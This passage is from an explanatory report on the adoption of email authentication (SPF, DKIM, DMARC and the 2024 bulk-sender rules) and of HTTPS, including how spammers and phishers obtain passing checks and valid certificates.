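Other reasons were practical. Some administrators did not control their organisation's DNS entries. Large universities often have departments that buy email marketing tools without telling the central IT office, so nobody has a full list of legitimate senders. If an administrator leaves one out of a strict record, the organisation's own mail may bounce. One administrator considered DKIM too fragile to prioritise, because rewrapping the lines of a message could invalidate its signature.

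These worries help explain why many adopters chose lenient settings. When Bayer and colleagues simulated the SPF check on 77.5 million domains with records, 46% returned "softfail" and only 37.5% returned "fail". So about 12% of the 247 million domains surveyed gave receivers a definite reason to reject.

### Records that authorise too much

Published SPF records can also contain errors. Czybik and colleagues merged five monthly lists of popular websites, fetched every SPF record and followed its references to other domains' records. They found errors in 2.9% of the records, or about 211,000 domains. Some were typos, such as "ipv4" for "ip4". Others came from hosting companies. SPF allows a check to trigger at most ten DNS lookups, but one large host, Bluehost, recommended a record that needed 14. The researchers emailed nearly 112,000 warnings to domain operators, and two weeks later 3.3%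 of the errors were gone.

Over-broad permissions were much more common than errors. About a third of the domains with SPF records authorised fewer than 20 addresses, but 34.7% authorised more than 100,000. Most owners of the domains in the second group had copied an instruction from their mail provider to include its whole list of servers, which covered 491,520 addresses for Microsoft and 328,960 for Google.

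A provider's safety depends more on whether strangers can send from its addresses than on how many it has. Even a provider with half a million addresses is safe if it stops each customer from using other customers' domains. To test whether providers do this, Czybik and colleagues rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30 in total and sent forged messages to themselves. Through four of the five, they could send mail that passed SPF for 26,095 domains belonging to others, including banks, health insurers and political parties. One of those four companies was unsafe despite authorising only 514 addresses.

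For a receiver that favours authenticated mail, an SPF record that authorises a host that fails to block forgeries is worse than no record. A forgery sent through that host returns "pass" and is treated as authenticated, while a forgery of a domain without SPF returns "none" and gets no credit.

### What a pass is worth when spammers can get one

Spammers can pass SPF and DKIM without exploiting anyone's mistakes by registering a domain, listing their own server in its SPF record and signing their messages with their own DKIM key. Kitterman warns receivers that spammers may do this with disposable domains. Bayer and colleagues found that the vast majority of domains used for spam were registered for a malicious purpose rather than hijacked from legitimate owners, so most spammers have the control over the DNS that this requires.

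Compliance may be easier for a spammer than for an honest organisation. A university has to track down every department's newsletter tool and worry about its mailing lists, but a spammer with a new domain and one server needs only a single line. Separation in Mittal's model depends on faking being harder than complying honestly. If it is no harder, or even easier, the model predicts pooling. If spammers adopt sooner than others, passing the check becomes evidence that a message is spam.

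Whether that has happened depends on how much wanted and unwanted mail passes the checks. Surveys of domains cannot measure this because they do not distinguish honest owners from dishonest ones or account for how much mail each domain sends. But among the less popular domains, Czybik and colleagues found many SPF records that authorized blocks of about 16.8 million addresses, mostly on domains ending in ".top". They note that malicious senders could use these domains to send mail from many machines, but they do not show that anyone does.

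Defenders of authentication reply that it was meant to identify senders, not to certify their good conduct. Crocker and colleagues describe a verified domain as a reliable identifier to which receivers can attach trust and reputation. Kitterman argues that a domain's reputation is likely to be more accurate than a network address's, because domains tend to be more stable. On this view, a spammer who authenticates helps receivers, who can link each message to earlier ones and block the whole domain. Receivers can also run fewer checks on mail from a bank with a long good record, and a forger cannot easily use that record.

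This answer works well for domains with a history but poorly for new ones. Suppose a domain costs $10 and each delivered spam message earns a tenth of a cent. The spammer breaks even after 10,000 deliveries, so reputation deters spam only if receivers block the domain before then. Receivers could limit how much mail they accept from an unfamiliar domain, but honest newcomers would face the same limit. The trip planner could similarly cap its spending with an unknown booking agent.

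Crocker and colleagues consider it reasonable to give unauthenticated mail no trust and no positive reputation, which is milder than assuming it is bad. An unsigned message then starts from the same position as a signed one from an unknown domain, and the receiver has to judge both by other evidence, such as content.

Reputation is also less useful when it belongs to a domain the reader never sees. A fraudster can pass SPF with their own domain in MAIL FROM while putting a bank's address in the From line. DKIM allows this too, because the signing domain can differ from the visible one. The receiver's software then checks the fraudster's reputation while the reader relies on the bank's. DMARC prevents this by requiring the visible domain to match one that SPF or DKIM has verified, but a fraudster can still register a misspelling of the bank's name and authenticate that.

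## DMARC: published policies, enforced policies and the 2024 sender rules

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) requires the domain that SPF or DKIM verifies to match the one the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers how to treat messages that fail.

The 2015 version of DMARC was an informational document. On 20 May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a revision on its Standards Track (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026). *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines the protocol, and two companion documents cover its reports.

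### One forged invoice under each policy

A hotel that adopts DMARC publishes one more line in the DNS, under its domain name with "_dmarc" in front:

`v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; rua=mailto:reports@hotel.example`

The "p" tag gives the policy, which can be "none", "quarantine" or "reject". The "rua" tag gives an address for aggregate reports, which participating mail providers send about once a day. These reports show which servers sent mail in the hotel's name and whether it passed.

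Suppose a fraudster emails a guest an invoice with billing@hotel.example in the From line. The fraudster puts their own domain in MAIL FROM, lists their server in that domain's SPF record and signs the message with that domain's DKIM key. SPF and DKIM both pass. The guest's provider then looks up the DMARC record for hotel.example, the domain in the From line, and compares hotel.example with the domain that SPF and DKIM verified. The two don't match, so the message fails DMARC.

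By default, a subdomain such as news.hotel.example counts as a match, though an owner can require identical names. A message needs only one matching pass, from either SPF or DKIM. If a guest forwards a genuine message and forwarding breaks SPF, the message still passes as long as the hotel's DKIM signature is intact.

What happens to the forged invoice depends on the hotel's record and on whether the provider follows it.

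| Hotel's record | What it tells providers | Forged invoice | Genuine message that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Nothing | The provider's usual filters decide | The usual filters decide |
| "none" | The hotel has no preference | The usual filters decide, but a report can alert the hotel | The usual filters decide, but a report can alert the hotel |
| "quarantine" | Failing mail is suspicious | Goes to the spam folder | Goes to the spam folder |
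| "reject" | Failing mail is not a valid use of the name | The provider refuses it | The provider refuses it |

Providers may depart from a domain's policy. Herr and Levine also forbid them to reject a message solely because that policy is "reject". Without other evidence, a provider must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine".

A strict DMARC policy resembles the announcement Ozment and Schechter proposed, in which adopters declare that they always sign their mail. In effect, each domain owner chooses whether its own domain fails open or fails closed. Failing closed is safe only if nearly all of the owner's genuine mail passes DMARC checks, which depends partly on how other people's servers handle it.

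### Yahoo and the mailing lists

In April 2014 Yahoo changed the DMARC policy for yahoo.com to "reject". A bank can do this fairly safely because it mostly emails its customers directly, but Yahoo's addresses belonged to ordinary people, many of whom posted to mailing lists.

When a Yahoo user posted to a mailing list, the list's server sent the message to every subscriber with the user's address still in the From line. Lists pass SPF only for their own domain and often break DKIM signatures. When the signature broke, no verified domain matched yahoo.com, so the message failed DMARC and providers that followed Yahoo's policy refused it.

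The damage spread to people who had never used Yahoo. Herr and Levine explain that list software can wrongly take such refusals to mean that a subscriber's address no longer works, and remove it. Suppose a list has 1,000 subscribers, 400 of them at providers that follow "reject", and its software removes an address after five refusals. Five posts from Yahoo users would then unsubscribe all 400. The policy protected Yahoo's name, but much of the harm fell on list operators and their subscribers, who had no say in it.

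Mailing lists adapted to DMARC by changing the From line. Some now show the list's own address, and others rewrite each author's address into one at the list's domain. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. Engineers have spent a decade on alternatives that would leave the From line unchanged, but none is widely used.

Yahoo published "reject", but the revised standard advises against this for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Domains that still want to publish it should first spend at least a month at "none", then just as long at "quarantine", and compare the results. Herr and Levine doubt that this will help much, observing that few organisations consider how their policy affects mail that reaches its readers indirectly, and few receivers make allowances for such mail.

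### The rules for bulk senders

Until 2024, lacking a DMARC record seldom had consequences for a domain. In October 2023 Google announced requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo backed the same changes. Kumaran (2023) argued in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders secured their systems poorly, which let attackers hide among them. The rules took effect in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

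| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com and its other consumer services |
| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both must pass |
| Visible domain | Must match SPF or DKIM | Must match SPF or DKIM | Must match SPF or DKIM |
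| Minimum DMARC policy | "none" | "none" | "none" |

Google's *Email sender guidelines* also require smaller senders to use SPF or DKIM, but not DMARC. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the bulk threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, and mail from its subdomains counts towards the total. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* strongly recommend, but do not require, a reporting address. Yahoo deliberately leaves its bulk threshold vague. Resend's *Deliverability guides*, written for customers of its email-sending service, quote Yahoo's definition as "a significant volume of mail".

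All three companies therefore accept a policy under which the sender requests no action from receivers. The requirement that the visible domain match is more substantial, because bulk senders must fix their own mail to meet it.

Enforcement became stricter in 2025. Microsoft had planned to send non-compliant mail to the junk folder first, but on 29 April it announced on its *email protection basics* page that it would reject such mail from 5 May instead, to avoid confusion about why messages were in junk. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* page still describes the junk folder as the first step, whereas its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* page describes the message as rejected.

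Google began with gradual enforcement and stepped it up in November 2025, warning of temporary and permanent rejections. The penalties are harsher for failing authentication than for lacking a DMARC policy. Google lists permanent error codes for bulk mail that fails SPF or DKIM. For a missing DMARC record, it lists only a temporary code, which slows the sender's mail, and the loss of help with delivery problems.

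Strict rules also catch some legitimate mail. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the matching requirement. Microsoft requires both SPF and DKIM to pass, and forwarding often breaks SPF. In a comment on *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's announcement of the rules, one user described buying event tickets with a personal address that forwards to an Outlook.com account. The verification message never arrived, and the user was sure that Outlook.com had refused it. Nobody confirmed the cause, but the failure is consistent with how the rules would affect a forwarded message.

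### What large receivers could and could not force

Google and Yahoo could penalise senders that had not adopted DMARC without waiting for other receivers to do the same, because together they served a large enough share of many senders' recipients to push adoption past its threshold.

Suppose a shop earns 100 from its mailings, 40 of it from customers with Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook.com addresses, and could lose up to that 40 if it doesn't comply. Publishing a "none" record costs perhaps 1, so it publishes one. Moving to "reject" might cost 10, because the shop must trace every service that sends mail in its name and may still lose some genuine messages. But no receiver refuses its mail for staying at "none", so "reject" brings no extra deliveries. The shop will move to "reject" only if protecting its name from forgers is worth more than 10 to it, which is probably true of a bank but probably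 not of a small shop. The rules should therefore lead many more senders to publish records, with most newcomers stopping at "none".

Google and Microsoft also apply their rules only to personal accounts, so a supplier that writes mainly to other businesses has much less reason to comply. The two companies' business services received mail for 38.6% of the domains that accept it, according to Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which analysed an 18 July 2026 scan of the million most popular domains. On the page of Microsoft's announcement, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a reply to a question about extending the rules to businesses said that companies have complex mail flows that can break DMARC.

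Evidence from senders fits this account. Valimail, a company that sells email authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Berezin found a visible step up in DMARC adoption after the rules. About a year after the announcement, dmarcian, another vendor, reported in *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* that the vast majority of new adopters had stayed at "none", and it expected them to remain there until Google or Yahoo asked for more.

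Google's own figures support the rules. Citing a Forbes report, Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* says that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same comparison, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. An earlier, milder rule also had a large effect. Kumaran reported a 75% fall in unauthenticated messages after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022.

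These falls are large, and Google is well placed to measure them, but they are falls in unauthenticated messages, not in fraudulent ones. If a spammer sets up SPF and DKIM and keeps sending, the number of unauthenticated messages falls just as it does when a legitimate business complies. Kumaran wrote that the 2022 rule had helped block billions of malicious messages, but gave no figure for how much fraud still got through.

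### Publication without enforcement

Two scans in the summer of 2026 measured how many domains had a DMARC policy stricter than "none". Berezin's covered the top million domains. The other, by the email security company Palisade, covered 99,300 of the top 100,000. Chenard, who heads Palisade, described it in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, on a site run by the non-profit Internet Society.

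| | Berezin, 18 July 2026 | Chenard, 14 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Top million | 99,300 of the top 100,000 |
| Share with a DMARC record | 45.8% (458,467 domains) | 58.1% |
| Share of those that enforce | 46.9% | 64.0% |
| Share of all domains that enforce | About 21.5% | About 37% |

Popularity probably explains much of the difference. The most visited sites tend to belong to larger organisations, which have more staff to manage their mail and more reason to fear impersonation. Chenard found a similar pattern by type of mail service. Among domains whose incoming mail went through a specialist security gateway, 94.7% had a record and 76.0% of those enforced it, after adjusting for popularity. For Google's business service, the figures were 80.6% and 62.1%. Chenard cautions that this does not show that the choice of provider improves authentication. Organisations that buy a gateway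 may simply care more about security.

Berezin and Chenard also define enforcement differently. Berezin counted a domain as enforcing only if it applied "quarantine" or "reject" to all failing mail. The older standard let owners apply a policy to only a percentage of that mail, using a tag that the 2026 revision removed. Chenard counted domains with either policy and did not mention a percentage test. Berezin's top million also includes about 340,000 domains that do not advertise a mail server. Their owners may see less need for a DMARC record, although forgers can use those names too.

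Berezin also found that the share of domains publishing a DMARC policy that enforce it had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. About 4,300 new "none" records would have produced this fall with no change in the number of enforcing domains, and the list of popular domains changes from day to day, so the fall does not show that domains were abandoning enforcement. One month is too short to establish a decline, but the result suggests that enforcement was not catching up with publication more than two years after the rules began.

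The most common record of all, which Berezin found word for word on 58,064 domains, was:

`v=DMARC1; p=none;`

Another 32,682 domains had the same line without the final semicolon. Together, the two groups made up a fifth of all domains with a record and over a third of those that did not enforce.

### A first stage or a formality

Defenders of the minimum see "none" as the start of a process. The revised standard defines a "monitoring mode", in which the domain owner publishes "none", collects reports and uses them to find and fix genuine mail that fails. Herr and Levine warn that this may take many months. A university that does not know which newsletter tools its departments use would be reckless to start with "reject". Microsoft advises moving gradually from "none" to "quarantine" to "reject". In a reply on the announcement page, it said it had set the minimum low because it wanted stricter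 authentication over time "without causing major email disruptions".

If Google had required a "reject" policy in February 2024, many legitimate organisations would have had to publish one and lose some mail elsewhere, or lose their mail to Gmail. The Yahoo episode shows that publishing "reject" would also have disrupted other people's mailing lists. The standard advises some domains never to use "reject", so getting every domain to adopt it is the wrong goal. Google itself announced "quarantine" rather than "reject" for gmail.com.

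The rules may also protect some domains even when the owner's policy does not. Microsoft expects every message sent in a high-volume domain's name to pass DMARC. Taken literally, this means Outlook.com would refuse an invoice forged in a large retailer's name even if the retailer published "none". The protection covers only inboxes at providers with such a rule. Google says it generally handles DMARC failures according to the domain's own policy.

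Critics answer that many owners have not started the process. Receivers must not send aggregate reports to a domain that gives no address for them, so the roughly 90,000 domains with the bare record receive none. These domains do not meet the standard's definition of monitoring, and their owners cannot use reports to learn whether a stricter policy would be safe. Chenard found that 20.7% of publishers in the smaller sample had no reporting address either. Berezin calls such records "copy-pasted starter policies". Owners can easily find one to copy, since Microsoft's support page for rejected senders gives `v=DMARC1; p=none` as its example of a DMARC record.

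The critics are right about these bare records. It is less clear whether they are right about domains that publish "none" with a reporting address, since a snapshot does not show whether the owner reads the reports. Following the same domains for several years would settle the question. Reading the reports takes work. One reader who runs a mail server for family members told Berezin that they had considered "quarantine" but had no time to process the reports, and feared that a stricter policy would make delivery to Google and Hotmail even worse.

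Large receivers could raise the minimum, and the earlier model suggests that senders would follow if refusing left them worse off than complying. The least disruptive next step might be to require a working reporting address, which would give domain owners the information they need without blocking any more forwarded mail. Governments can also mandate DMARC. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026), a study of critical infrastructure in Chile, concludes from earlier research that a binding mandate for a defined group of organisations best predicts rapid adoption, citing a directive to US federal agencies. A government can order an agency to find all its senders by a deadline, whereas Google cannot see inside the organisations that email its users.

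Stricter policies would still not separate honest senders from dishonest ones. A spammer with a new domain and a single server can publish "reject" on the first day, long before a university could do so safely. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. Google and Yahoo therefore need other evidence, such as user complaints. Their rules require bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, and authentication helps by tying each complaint to a domain. A bulk sender that exceeds the limit cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

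## HTTPS: from minority practice to browser default

Web encryption has spread much further than email authentication, which is still being adopted after two decades. Encryption was an option that few websites took up at first, but it became nearly universal. In October 2026, Google's Chrome browser began asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

### What HTTPS protects

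HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything unencrypted. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read a page or change it on the way. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted channel. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections: outsiders cannot read the traffic, they cannot alter it, and the browser knows that it has reached the domain it asked for. An eavesdropper may still learn the domain's name.

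The third protection depends on a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a server's encryption key. Browsers trust certain organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue certificates. Suppose a hotel wants one for hotel.example. The authority can ask the hotel to put a particular file on its website, which only someone in control of the site can do. Once the authority finds that file, it signs the certificate. A guest's browser checks the signature and confirms that the server holds the matching key.

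This process doesn't test the hotel's honesty. A thief who registers hotel-refunds.example controls that domain and can get a certificate in the same way. A guest who enters a card number there sends it to the thief over an encrypted connection. The certificate is evidence only of the site's domain name, not of the person or company behind it.

### From a third of page loads to nearly all

Chrome loaded about 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, according to Google's *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The share has largely stopped growing since then.

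These figures are shares of page loads, and a few large sites attract a large share of visits. In February 2017 most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, but Felt and colleagues found that only 40% of the million most popular sites supported it, and 10% sent visitors to it by default. Among the top 100 sites, 87% supported it. Use also varied by country. In Chrome on Windows, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in the United States, 58% in India, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea.

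Browsing habits also affect the measured share of page loads that use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine results, all on HTTP sites. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten uses HTTPS. The other returns to the search page after each result, so half of the page loads do. The long rise in HTTPS use is far too large for browsing habits to explain, but small differences between surveys mean little.

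The share of page loads using HTTPS and the share of sites using it can rise for different reasons. A few dozen large companies could greatly raise the share of page loads by switching, but raising the share of sites required decisions about millions of small sites, whose owners had less money and expertise.

### What persuaded websites to switch

Large sites moved early. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the number that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017. Much of that growth came from sites that already supported HTTPS and switched to it as the default, so they did not need a cheaper certificate. Felt and colleagues credit growing public demand and the appeal of browser features that work only over HTTPS. Industry campaigns for encryption had begun after reports of widespread surveillance and tampering. Felt and colleagues worked on browsers, so their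 explanation is informed, but their study did not test it.

The cost of certificates was a problem for smaller sites. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain, according to the paper *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed the fee and most of the work. Software on a web server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, which encourages owners to automate renewal. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names.

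Let's Encrypt also did not have to reach the tipping point that Ozment and Schechter described. An earlier standard, DANE, lets domain owners authenticate their servers through the DNS. No major browser supported it because hardly any servers used it, and servers had no reason to use it without browser support. Let's Encrypt arranged for an established authority to vouch for its certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them immediately and a site could benefit without waiting for anyone else to adopt.

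Let's Encrypt can have contributed directly to only a small part of the rise in HTTPS page loads, based on the evidence in Aas and colleagues' own paper. In January 2019 about 35% of the top million sites with HTTPS used Let's Encrypt, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of the full connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and used Let's Encrypt by then, 75% had previously had HTTPS through another authority. The University of Michigan's *How Let's Encrypt doubled the percentage of secure websites in four years* (2019) credited the project with the whole rise in HTTPS use. Researchers at the university had helped to found the project.

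Let's Encrypt had a greater effect among small sites. Aas and colleagues report that most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, found that it had issued 17% of the certificates on sites below the top 10,000, compared with 4% on those above. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29% of the less popular ones moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of the top ones. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *No domain left behind*, found that in its first year it was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market, and *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016), covering the same period, found more use among less popular domains. Small sites evidently preferred free certificates, although these findings do not show how many would otherwise have gone without.

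Many site owners still had work to do even when certificates were free. Mirian and colleagues found that sites whose server software worked with Let's Encrypt's automatic tool were no more likely to have HTTPS than others. The choice of hosting company mattered more. The team signed up with eight providers as ordinary customers to see how each handled certificates.

| Provider | HTTPS for a new customer | Less popular sites with HTTPS, August 2017 |
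|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| Digital Ocean | Customer obtains and installs the certificate | 50.7% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49.2% |
| GoDaddy | Usually costs extra | 23.8% |
| None (self-hosted) | Owner does everything | 25.4% |

The pattern did not hold everywhere. OVH switched HTTPS on automatically for new sites, but its customers were no more likely to have it than Digital Ocean's, possibly because OVH had not converted older sites. Cloudflare's customers may also have already cared more about security.

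The cause of adoption is clearer where a host switched its customers in bulk. Aas and colleagues report that about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some, such as Squarespace and Wix, obtained certificates for every customer, who didn't have to do anything or even know about it. The largest companies that did this accounted for 34% of the names on Let's Encrypt certificates. In these cases the host's decision plainly caused its customers' adoption, although free, automated certificates made the decision affordable. The host did the work for millions of sites at once, including small ones that might never have found HTTPS worth the trouble.

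A White House order requiring HTTPS on federal websites also increased adoption. Support across executive-branch domains went from a clear minority to a clear majority after the order, according to 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017). 18F, a technology team inside the government, also found that federal sites had overtaken the private sector, so the general trend alone is unlikely to explain the change.

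The evidence for the remaining incentives is weaker. In 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search rankings, but called the preference "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say only that this preference encourages adoption in theory. Justia (2017), a company that blogged from a Google conference, reported that the technology site CNET had feared switching would reduce its search traffic, speed and advertising income, but all three improved. CNET's experience may have reassured other companies, but it does not show that rankings led anyone to switch.

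Browser makers also reserved some new features for HTTPS, including service workers (scripts that can keep a site working offline) and access to a visitor's location. Felt and colleagues name service workers as a motive for large sites but do not measure their effect. The restriction would not have pushed sites with no use for such features to adopt HTTPS.

Warning labels came later, in early 2017, when Firefox and Chrome began warning people who entered passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. Chrome eventually marked all HTTP pages "Not secure". Most desktop browsing already used HTTPS by February 2017, so the labels cannot explain the first half of the rise in HTTPS use, though they may have helped with the second. The digital-rights group EFF (2017) reported that HTTPS use rose from about half of traffic in February to 66% of pages by the end of the year. But Let's Encrypt and the hosting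 companies were expanding during the same months, so the timing alone cannot show how much the labels contributed.

### Chrome asks before opening an insecure site

By 2020 only a small minority of pages still used HTTP, but they were not disappearing. Thompson and colleagues found that the largest group was on private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, where people configure a home router. Excluding these raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Many other sites used HTTP only for an instant before redirecting visitors to an HTTPS page.

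A warning label does little when an insecure page redirects immediately, because the page is gone before the browser can show the label. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) add in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users may overlook a label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. An attacker who controls the network needs only one insecure page load to send someone to a malicious site.

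Google's remedy was "Always Use Secure Connections", a Chrome setting it introduced as an option in 2022. When it is on, Chrome tries HTTPS first. If the site does not support HTTPS, Chrome warns the user before loading the page that attackers could see or change the traffic, and lets the user continue or go back. A later version applied only to public sites.

Google tested that version as the default for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. In 2026 Google turned it on first for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing protection. It had planned the wider change for Chrome 154, which it released on 22 September according to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 154*. On 21 October it announced that the warning was on by default for everyone. Pogorelec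 (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes early figures from the full rollout, which were lower than those from the test. Nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

This is a softened form of failing closed. Chrome interrupts the connection with a warning, but the user can continue. Chrome does not repeat the warning for the same site unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. Users can also turn the warnings off. Refusing the connection outright would protect users more but cut them off from old sites they still need.

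Private addresses are exempt because their owners cannot easily comply. Many home networks use 192.168.0.1, so there is no single owner for a certificate authority to verify. The risk is also lower, since an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Websites that configure home devices often stayed on HTTP because browsers blocked HTTPS pages from contacting devices that lacked certificates. Chrome now lets HTTPS pages contact these devices with the user's permission.

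Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption made stronger measures possible. Suppose someone opens 500 public pages a week. If 40% use HTTPS, as in 2015, 300 pages could trigger a warning. If 98% do, only 10 could, and Chrome does not warn about sites the person visits regularly. People who see warnings all the time may also stop paying attention to them, a risk that Felt and colleagues raised in 2017.

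This fits the earlier finding that fail-open stops being worthwhile as adoption nears completion. With HTTPS, the danger from a single hijacked page load stayed about the same, while the number of harmless pages that a warning would interrupt fell sharply. Google also used the coming change to press the remaining sites to switch. A year ahead, it contacted companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Many of them could have switched without much difficulty but had never made it a priority.

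### Phishing sites with valid certificates

Phishing sites, which imitate trusted ones to steal passwords or money, also adopted HTTPS. The security firm PhishLabs tracks the share that use it, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes the figures. The share was just over 10% in mid-2017, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions, and more than a third by the second quarter of 2018, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2018* (2018). Digital Transactions put it at about 55% in mid-2019 and 77.6% in the second quarter of 2020. It then levelled off, at 83% in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) and 82% in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021).

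Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing Initial Access Report* (2026) says that 87% of the malicious activity the company blocked in 2025 arrived over encrypted channels. This more recent figure covers more than phishing sites, and Zscaler sells tools for inspecting encrypted traffic. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) describes valid and often free certificates as routine on phishing pages.

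Cheaper certificates helped criminals as well as small businesses. A fraudster with a new domain can get a free certificate automatically, and one who hijacks a legitimate site can use its existing certificate. In Mittal's terms, faking costs nothing extra, so honest and dishonest sites pool, meaning that a certificate doesn't distinguish them. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* found early signs of abuse in 2016 and called low cost "a double-edged sword".

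Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse or revoke certificates for harmful sites. Let's Encrypt used to check each domain against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but it stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority cannot monitor a site's content from day to day and can only penalize a whole domain. A news site could lose its certificate because of one infected advertisement, whereas a browser can warn about a single page. A check before issuing would also miss many new phishing domains because they have no record yet.

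Phishers' use of certificates helps investigators in one way, because public logs record new certificates. *PhishLang* (2024), a phishing detection system, monitors such a log for new sites. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it scanned 42.7 million domains and flagged 25,796 sites as phishing. Defenders of email authentication similarly argue that a bad sender who authenticates becomes easier to track.

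A certificate's issuer would be a weak clue to phishing even if phishers favoured free authorities. Suppose 70% of phishing sites and 40% of honest ones used Let's Encrypt. If 1% of all sites were phishing, a Let's Encrypt certificate would raise the probability to only about 1.7%. If a browser distrusted sites with these certificates, most of the sites affected would be honest.

### Extended validation and the end of the padlock

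Extended-validation (EV) certificates were harder for phishers to get because the certificate authority checks documents about the organisation behind a site as well as its control of the domain. Mirian and colleagues found that GoDaddy charged $199 for an EV certificate and $60 for one that verified only control of the domain. Browsers used to display EV certificates differently from others.

Phishing sites rarely had EV certificates, but few honest sites paid for them either, so the lack of one was little evidence of phishing. In the second quarter of 2021, PhishLabs found no EV certificates issued to attackers, although it found two phishing sites on hacked servers that had them. In Mirian and colleagues' data, EV made up 7.6% of certificates on the top 10,000 sites and 4.2% on the rest. If 4.2% of honest sites and no phishing sites have EV, the lack of it raises the odds that a site is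 phishing by only about 4%.

The special display could have helped customers of a bank that always used EV, but only if they remembered to expect it and noticed when an imitation site lacked it. Aas and colleagues cite research showing that users did not notice or understand the difference between types of certificate. By 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had dropped the display or were about to.

People noticed the ordinary padlock but could take it as approval of the site itself, when it meant only that the connection was encrypted. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon in 2023. By then, browsers had moved towards marking HTTP as insecure instead of marking HTTPS as safe.

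Rough figures show why that made sense. The share of phishing sites with HTTPS, divided by the share of ordinary page loads with it, is the factor by which the presence of HTTPS multiplies the odds that a page is phishing. The same calculation for pages without HTTPS gives the effect of its absence.

| | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page loads over HTTPS | About 50% | About 97% |
| Phishing sites with HTTPS | About 10% | 82% |
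| Odds of phishing if HTTPS is present | Multiplied by 0.2 | Multiplied by 0.85 |
| Odds of phishing if HTTPS is absent | Multiplied by 1.8 | Multiplied by 6 |

The comparison mixes page loads with sites, so the exact values are unreliable, especially the last. If 95% of ordinary page loads used HTTPS in 2021, the 6 would fall to 3.6, and if 99% did, it would rise to 18. The direction of the change is clearer. In 2017, looking for the padlock was a useful, if imperfect, way to avoid phishing. By 2021, the padlock was almost no evidence that a site was honest, though a missing one had become a stronger warning.

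The absence of HTTPS is a warning sign of phishing only while phishing sites use HTTPS less often than honest sites do. If 97% of phishing sites also used it, its absence would not help distinguish them from honest sites. It would still show that the connection was open to tampering, which is the danger Chrome's prompt describes. The cause is usually an outdated site or a careless redirect, but an attacker may also have forced the connection back to HTTP.

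## Connections that continue when a security check fails

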